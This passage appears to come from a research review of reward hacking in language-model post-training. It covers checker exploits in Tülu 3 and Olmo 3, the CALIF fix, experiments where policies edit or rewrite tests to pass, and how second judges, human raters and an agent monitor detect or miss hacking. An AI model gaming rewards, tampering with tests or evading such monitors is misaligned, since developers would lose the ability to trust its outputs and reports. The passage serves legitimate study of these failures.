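Quality fell in all five set-ups when the checker alone supplied the reward. Some loss may be unavoidable, because a constraint can rule out the best answer. To see how much was avoidable, Yoon and colleagues looked at prompts where the starting model failed the check and the trained model passed. Quality on these prompts fell by 2.05 points with the checker's reward alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. The 0.28 figure may understate CALIF's effect on quality, because its policies met fewer constraints overall, and the ones they met could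 have been easier to combine with a real answer.

Three further benchmarks grade responses against lists of criteria, many of which no simple program could check. Policies trained on the checker's reward beat their starting models in 14 of 45 comparisons, while the CALIF policies did so in 40. On one benchmark, the pass rate of the smallest Qwen3 model without written reasoning fell from 18.08% to 12.44% after training. On another, its score for formatting, the category closest to the training constraints, barely changed, from 50.70 to 50.45. These results are stronger evidence of reward hacking than the quality ratings alone, because the benchmarks assess instruction-following more broadly and most of the scores didn't improve.

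The researchers could run the test because the Allen Institute publishes intermediate checkpoints and training data. With only a final model, outsiders can't tell whether an empty answer comes from reinforcement learning or an earlier stage. But the experiment doesn't reproduce the institute's own run. It used GRPO instead of PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.001, a tenth of the weaker setting in the printed examples. These coefficients may not be directly comparable, because the algorithms and possibly the reward scales differ. The experiment shows that the Tülu 3 checkpoint can learn the exploit, but not how often the released model uses it.

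### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute also used verifiable rewards for its later Olmo 3 models, together with rewards for other tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes the full training curves for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The total reward and the reward for meeting constraints both rose steadily. Maths improved consistently, while the reward for code fluctuated. Response length increased and then levelled off, and the KL divergence from the reference model grew gradually. Scores from two verifiers of general quality also rose, and the report concludes from this that overall response quality was improving.

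But the two quality scores were part of what the policy was optimising, so their rise alone can't support that conclusion.

Yoon and colleagues evaluated the released models with a measure from outside their training. They compared three matched pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three, the later checkpoint met more constraints on IFBench but answered the requests less well. Its responses had also become less probable under the earlier checkpoint when that checkpoint was given the request without the constraint, which suggests that they had moved away from ordinary answers.

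The two findings can both be true. Olmo 3's policy may have improved on everyday questions while getting worse on requests with a constraint attached, and IFBench contains only requests with constraints. Comparing the released checkpoints also can't show that the constraint reward caused the decline, because reinforcement learning covered several tasks at once. But the separate training runs on Tülu 3 and Qwen3 make the constraint reward the most likely cause.

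IFBench scores measure only whether a response meets the constraint, so they would not have revealed the problem on their own. In one of the researchers' examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. It wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes. Three LLM judges gave this an average of 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint. An ordinary explanation containing exactly five numbers would also have passed. Among the leading models the researchers tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers. The researchers note that several developers, in their technical reports, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rely on these scores alone to measure instruction-following.

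### Rewarding the rest of the request

One way to close the gap is to bring back a reward model. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* added a general reward model's score to the checker's reward. The resulting policy followed constraints slightly less well than one trained on the checker alone, but still scored more than 5 points above its starting model. It also did better on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers.

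*IFDECORATOR* (2025) calls overoptimisation a critical weakness of RLVR for instruction-following and argues that mixing the two rewards only trades one ability against the other. It adds a separate check of whether the response fulfils the intent of the instruction. A language model performs this check, so the policy could in principle learn to mislead it, as policies have done with other LLM judges. Both approaches lose some of the simplicity that made a program attractive as a checker, and both require running another model during training.

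CALIF avoids the extra model. Yoon and colleagues begin with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. Then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator doesn't depend on the response, so the best response maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is high when the response meets the constraint, and the checker measures this well. The second term is high when the response is a natural answer to the request alone, but the checker's reward doesn't include this term. "Timberlike, unconnectedly" scores very high on the first term and very low on the second.

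The researchers tried the obvious fix, which was to estimate the second term with the reference model and add it to the reward. This created a new exploit, and the policy began repeating phrases because repeated text is easy to predict and therefore highly probable.

CALIF therefore rewards a range of probabilities instead of the highest. Before training, the starting model answers each request twice, once with the constraint and once without. The reference model then calculates the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. These two values become the limits of the range, and a response earns a reward according to where it falls:

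| Average log-probability of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the answer written with the constraint | The checker's score |
| Between the two answers | The checker's score, plus 0.1 if that score is above zero |
| Above the answer written without the constraint | 0 |

A bare list of keywords would probably fall below the range and still earn the checker's full score. CALIF therefore doesn't penalise the original exploit, but only gives a proper answer a slightly higher reward. This can be enough because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so once most of them pass the check, the extra 0.1 can determine which ones the policy learns from. The upper limit is stricter because text that is suspiciously easy to predict loses the whole reward.

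The method also assumes that the starting model answers unconstrained requests well. If its ordinary answers are padded, the range will favour padded responses. The small models in these experiments averaged only 4.51 out of 10 on constrained requests before training, and CALIF made them more compliant but left that score about the same.

### When the policy can change the test

Tülu 3's policy could not alter the programs that checked its output, so at most it could write text that passed. A coding agent may be able to edit the files used to test its work. Khalifa and colleagues built a small environment to study this. The policy receives a list of numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. One file holds the problem and a space for the expression, and another holds the test. The policy can edit both. It earns the training reward if the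 test passes, while a hidden check determines whether the expression solves the original problem.

They trained eight open-weight models with this reward. Six improved at the arithmetic and did not tamper with the test, although the loophole was available to them. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat.

The results changed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples contained a successful cheat. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, the cheating rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80% and 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and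 Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

A larger share of cheating examples overcame some of this resistance. When 5%, 10% or 20% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples were cheats, Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time in every case, though it reached that rate sooner with the higher shares. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19% of the time with 5% cheats, and roughly half the time with 10% or 20%.

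The fine-tuning data also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test so that it passed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems that the models had not trained on.

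The environment makes cheating unusually easy, so these rates are weak evidence about any released model. The filtering problem applies more widely, because developers often train on a stronger model's solutions after using a program to discard the failures. The program can't remove solutions that passed by cheating. Checking each expression against the original numbers and target would have caught the cheats in this environment, but a similar check wouldn't catch a response like the row of e's, which passes the original test on the original prompt.

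## Choosing checkpoints with second judges and human evaluation

A program that counts e's will always accept a row of them, so developers need a different measure to show that the response is useless. They have a natural opportunity to use one when they choose a model to release. Training produces many candidates from different settings, stages and checkpoints. If developers rank these candidates by the score used to train them, they may choose the one that exploits the score best.

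### Llama 2's four checks

Touvron and colleagues regard human evaluation as the gold standard but note that it doesn't always scale. From RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, they used cheaper checks as well:

1. They ranked the candidates in each iteration by how much they improved the scores of the latest reward models.
2. They also scored responses with a more general reward model, trained on a range of public preference datasets, to make sure that the first score hadn't drifted away from human preferences.
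3. They asked people to evaluate the major versions.
4. In the next labelling round, annotators compared responses from the new version with responses from its predecessor.

Meta gave Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, as its reason for the second check. It wrote, "We have not yet observed any such divergence," and hypothesized that "iterative model updates may be helping to prevent this". The updates could be to the reward models, the policies or both, since Meta updated them together.

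This is better evidence than no report at all, because the team did check, but its strength depends on what the checks could have detected. Touvron and colleagues don't give the second reward model's scores or say how large a gap they would have counted as divergence.

### Ranking candidates by reward

Meta selected training responses with the best reward model available at the time, then ranked the resulting candidate models with its latest reward models. Unless a newer reward model became available between the two steps, Meta used the same one for both, and human evaluators could not correct its mistakes if they saw only the top-ranked candidates.

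Meta had some reason to trust its reward models' scores. Three annotators rated the quality of responses to helpfulness and safety prompts on a seven-point scale, and the average reward rose with the rating. Touvron and colleagues concluded that the reward was a reasonable measure of a single response's quality, even though the reward models had trained only on comparisons between pairs of responses.

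But an average for each rating can hide a small number of exploits. Suppose people give 100 responses a rating of 2. Ninety of these have an average reward of 0.30, and the other ten contain an exploit and score 0.95. The average for the rating is still only about 0.37, so the curve looks normal. But if 20 good responses also score 0.95 or more, a third of the top-scoring responses are bad, and training reinforces the top-scoring responses. Asking people to rate the responses with the highest rewards would have been a more direct test. Touvron and colleagues also don't say which version of Llama 2 wrote the responses, so the ratings may not cover the behavior of later versions.

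### What a second reward model can detect

The second reward model could reveal an error only if it didn't make the same error itself. Write the two scores for a response as

r₁ = q + s + e₁

r₂ = q + s + e₂

where q is the response's true quality, s is an error that both reward models make, and e₁ and e₂ are their separate errors. The difference between the scores is e₁ − e₂, so the shared error cancels out. If both reward models overrate padded answers by 0.5, both scores rise as padding spreads, and the gap between them stays the same.

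Meta's second reward model trained only on public preference data, and the main ones trained partly on the same data, which was an obvious source of shared errors. People who label public datasets may also share Meta's annotators' taste for long or confident answers. In the ensemble experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, a language model that had not trained on the preference data detected declines in quality that a larger reward model trained on it had missed.

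A reward model trained only on public data may also be a poor judge of Llama 2's responses. The two public reward models that Meta tested agreed with its annotators on only 52.8% and 53.8% of helpfulness pairs. Suppose people prefer the old version's answer to the new version's on 60% of prompts. A judge that agrees with them 53.8% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction, would score the old version higher on only 50.8% of prompts. Meta's helpfulness validation set had 584 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the result would look like a tie. Even at the 63.2% accuracy of Meta's own helpfulness reward model, the figure would be just 52.6%. Meta's second reward model may have been better than the public ones, but Touvron and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

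### GPT-4 as a more neutral judge

Meta also measured how often Llama 2 beat ChatGPT on the 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2 won more than half of the comparisons on both sets after RLHF-V3. Meta thought these reward models might favour Llama 2, so it repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, putting the two responses in random order. Llama 2's lead was smaller, although its latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

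Reward hacking would produce a smaller lead, but so would random errors in the reward model. GPT-4's judgments may also have been biased toward the style of ChatGPT, which comes from the same company. They matched the choices of Meta's annotators less often than the reward models' judgments did, so they were more independent of the training but less accurate on individual pairs.

How the gap between the two judges changed across versions matters more than its final size. If each new version had gained more under Meta's reward models than under GPT-4, that would have suggested that the policy was learning to score well with those reward models in particular. Touvron and colleagues discuss the size of the lead under each judge, but not whether the gap grew.

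### Llama 2's human evaluation

For the final comparison with ChatGPT, Meta used 4,173 prompts, just over half of them multi-turn conversations. Three people compared each pair of responses, shown in random order, and rated on a seven-point scale which was better, "helpful while also being safe and honest". Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%.

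Without the ties, Llama 2 won about 53% of the time with human judges. Meta's published GPT-4 win rate, which also excludes ties, was above 60%. Llama 2's lead therefore shrank as the judges became less like the ones that trained it. The whole difference can't be attributed to reward hacking, because the people and GPT-4 judged different prompts, and the people had to weigh helpfulness, safety and honesty in one answer.

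Human raters also disagreed a good deal. Meta used Gwet's AC2 to measure agreement, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and were lower for evenly matched models, such as Llama 2 and ChatGPT, than when one model was clearly better. Successive checkpoints of one model are likely to be evenly matched, so raters may agree least when a developer needs them to choose between checkpoints. Adding raters may not help much, since Meta had tried five per comparison in earlier experiments and the results did not change significantly.

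The set-up of the test affected the results more than the gap between the models did. ChatGPT had no standard system prompt (standing instructions to the model), so Meta gave it Llama 2's, which includes instructions to answer safely and honestly. When Meta removed this prompt from ChatGPT and left Llama 2 unchanged, Llama 2's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. An eight-point effect could easily hide a modest decline from overoptimisation.

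Meta looked for an effect of length by dividing the comparisons into five groups by total word count, and found no trend in Llama 2's win rate. But the count combined the prompt and the response, so it didn't measure how much longer one response was than the other. Raters could prefer the longer response in all five groups without producing a trend. To test for padding, Meta would have had to sort the comparisons by the difference in length between the two responses.

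Touvron and colleagues list other limits, including that the prompts didn't cover coding or reasoning and that raters judged only the last response in each conversation. The published results also compare Llama 2 with other developers' models, a limit that matters particularly for reward hacking because a policy could pass its peak, get worse for another hundred iterations and still beat ChatGPT.

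Meta's fourth check, in which annotators compared each version with its predecessor, was better suited to finding such a decline. But Meta ran it only after picking the new version, and Touvron and colleagues don't report how often the new versions won. The same annotators' choices also became training data for the next reward model, so a habit they liked would have passed this check too. A decline in one narrow skill, such as rhyming in RLHF-V3, might also not show up in an overall preference.

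### Gemma's automatic rater

Google DeepMind used a second judge for a different decision, choosing the settings for reinforcement learning. In one sentence, *Gemma* reports that the team had a high-capacity model compare the policy's responses with those of baseline models, both to tune hyperparameters and to "additionally mitigate reward hacking". This is one of the few precautions stated in these reports that explicitly mention reward hacking.

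The report describes a similar procedure for supervised fine-tuning in more detail. The team had the new model and a baseline answer the same held-out prompts, shuffled the answers, and used a larger model to choose between them. Separate sets of prompts tested instruction-following, factual accuracy, creativity and safety. To bring the larger model's choices closer to people's, the team gave it written criteria and had it reason step by step.

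In reinforcement learning, a comparison like this can expose a run in which the reward goes up but the responses don't improve. If one setting gives the higher reward but another wins more comparisons, the developer can choose the second. Choosing among a few dozen runs also optimizes against the judge's scores far less than training on them would, so the policy has little opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses.

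The protection depends on which biases the judge has. Shuffling the answers counters a preference for whichever comes first, but not a preference for length or flattery, because a long or flattering answer remains so in either position. If the rater and the reward model both preferred padded answers, the comparison would have favoured the settings that produced more padding.

*Gemma* doesn't identify the rater or the hyperparameters it helped choose, report results from the comparisons, or describe any exploit. The sentence shows that the team took reward hacking seriously, but not that the rater detected any.

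The team had people compare its final release candidates with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct. The main results are for the updated Gemma 1.1 models. On about 1,000 prompts for creative writing, coding and instruction-following, the 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 61.2% and the 2-billion-parameter model 45%, with ties split evenly. On about 400 basic safety prompts, the rates were 63.5% and 60.1%. The team doesn't say whether these results decided which candidate it released.

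### Nemotron-4's human evaluation

Nvidia's human evaluation also came at the end. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, the final model is the checkpoint after the third round of RPO. Nvidia doesn't describe people choosing it over the checkpoints from earlier rounds. Nvidia used automatic measures for the choices between models that it does describe during alignment. It used MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 Turbo, to identify the best model for writing the harder preference pairs.

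The evaluation covered 136 prompts in ten categories. Trained annotators rated each response for helpfulness and truthfulness on a scale with five levels of quality and a sixth for complete failure to follow instructions. Nvidia then converted the ratings into wins, ties and losses against GPT-4-1106-preview. The percentages are consistent with 408 ratings, or three per prompt, with about 115 wins and 103 losses for Nemotron-4. The margin of 12 ratings is less than one standard error, so the test didn't show that either model was better.

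| Model | Rival | Prompts | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) | Win rate with ties split evenly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT | 4,173 | 36.0 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Mistral 7B v0.2 | About 1,000 | 52.2 | 18.1 | 29.8 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | Mistral 7B v0.2 | About 1,000 | 37.1 | 15.8 | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | GPT-4-1106-preview | 136 | 28.2 | 46.6 | 25.2 | 51.5 |

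The rows can't be used to rank the models against one another because their rivals, prompts and rating scales differ. Another limitation is that each row compares a model with another developer's model instead of with one of its own earlier checkpoints. None of the three reports describes people overruling an automatic score and rejecting the version that scored best.

Nvidia's evaluation also asked annotators whether each response was too short, about right or too long, which bears directly on reward hacking. Nvidia found that this improved the evaluation by separating annotators' taste in length from their judgement of quality. Annotators rated 20.1% of Nemotron-4's responses too long and about 79% the right length, compared with 25.7% and about 74% for GPT-4.

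So Nemotron-4 was not unusually wordy for its time. Nvidia didn't ask annotators the same question about the version of the model from before preference training, so the answers can't show whether that training made it wordier. Repeating the question at each stage would have been an easy way to find out.

### Held-back tests for Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Even a good evaluation becomes less useful if a team keeps adjusting its model to do well on it. Meta guarded against this in Llama 3's human evaluation by withholding the roughly 7,000 prompts from the teams that trained the model. Annotators again used a seven-point scale, but Meta counted a win only when they rated a response "better" or "much better", so a slight preference for one style did not count.

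Meta also chose checkpoints during Llama 3's development. In each round of rejection sampling, it usually drew responses from the previous round's best-performing checkpoint, or from the best one for a particular skill. In describing rejection sampling, Meta doesn't say whether it used people, benchmarks or the reward model to pick the best checkpoint. The method matters because if Meta chose a checkpoint for its reward, patterns in that checkpoint's responses would have carried over into the next round's training data.

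For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute divided their benchmarks into a development suite, which guided their decisions, and an unseen suite, whose scores they didn't look at while developing the models. Most skills appear in both suites, but safety has no unseen test. For maths, the development suite has GSM8K and MATH, while the unseen suite has a different collection from DeepMind. For following precise instructions, the development suite has IFEval, and the team built a new test, IFEval-OOD, for the unseen suite.

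The unseen suite can show whether the team's choices of data, algorithms and hyperparameters suited only the benchmarks it was watching. The suite is less certain to reveal the exploit the team found in its instruction-following runs, because new constraints don't help if a program still checks only those constraints.

Average scores can also hide losses. Between DPO and the final stage, the average for the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 79.6 to 80.7. Its MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3, but its HumanEval score for coding fell from 97.2 to 95.9. The coding loss is easy to accept given the gain in math, but anyone choosing by the average alone would have missed it.

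### Testing a second judge with a known bias

Developers can't easily tell how much a second judge misses, because they don't know what is wrong with the first one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding the flaw themselves. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using an LLM judge that scored each response against written criteria. They then added a bonus for one irrelevant habit:

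reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge detects the habit and 0 if it doesn't. The habits were using certain words, following a fixed layout, adding blessings, and praising the answer within the answer. The researchers tested each habit on instruction-following prompts and on health questions, for eight runs in all.

In six of the runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The other two runs, with blessings in instruction-following and the fixed layout in health, showed no reward hacking. The researchers suspect these habits were so rare in those settings that the policy would have needed much longer to discover them.

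They dated the start of reward hacking to the step when the bonus had opened a clear gap between the total reward and the clean score, and the habit had become common among top-scoring responses. The table gives that step, along with scores after training. The specialist benchmark is IFBench for instruction-following and HealthBench for health. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers in pairs.

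| Training prompts | Habit that earned the bonus | Start of hacking (step) | Specialist benchmark | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | None | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Instruction-following | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Instruction-following | Fixed layout | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
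| Health | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The starting points range from step 68 to step 478. A developer who compared the two scores once, at step 200, would have caught three of the six cases. Habits that were already common in good responses took hold early, because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Self-praise, which was at first more common in poor responses, took hold last.

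All six hacked policies did worse on the specialist benchmark than the policy trained without a bonus, but only two showed a clear drop on Arena-Hard. The policy that learned to praise its own instruction-following scored 9.6 points lower than the no-bonus policy on IFBench but 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may favor some of the same habits. Gemma's automatic rater also compared answers in pairs, so it could have had the same weakness, although its written criteria may have reduced it.

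The clean judge did much better than Arena-Hard, but the experiment favoured it. Its score differed from the total reward by exactly the bonus, so the gap between them measured only the added bias. Both judges ran on Qwen3.5-27B, and "clean" means only that the researchers hadn't added a bonus, so any preference the model already had would have affected the clean score too. The policy was also training to raise the clean score, which made up the rest of its reward. Even without a bonus, training on health questions lowered the WritingBench score from 4.5 to 4.1.

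People were good at recognising the habits once they knew what to look for. Five of the paper's authors labelled 120 responses from four of the runs, marking the habit as absent, emerging or dominant, without seeing the reward or the training step. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 85% of the time on average, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.90. Llama 2's raters, who judged which response was better overall, reached 0.37 to 0.55. The two studies used different agreement statistics, and the authors had practised on examples and knew their own study well, but the difference suggests that people answer a specific question, such as Nvidia's about length, more reliably than they judge overall quality.

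A developer has to know which habit to look for before asking a specific question about it. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built an AI agent that searches training logs for signs of reward hacking without seeing the clean score or being told the bias. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a habit that may be earning extra reward, and counts how often the habit occurs. The better version of the agent placed the start of hacking within 20 steps of the reference on average. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps and judged each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving it the reward scores didn't reduce that number. One answer that ends by praising itself may look harmless, and the problem becomes clear only when later answers do the same. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how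 often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.
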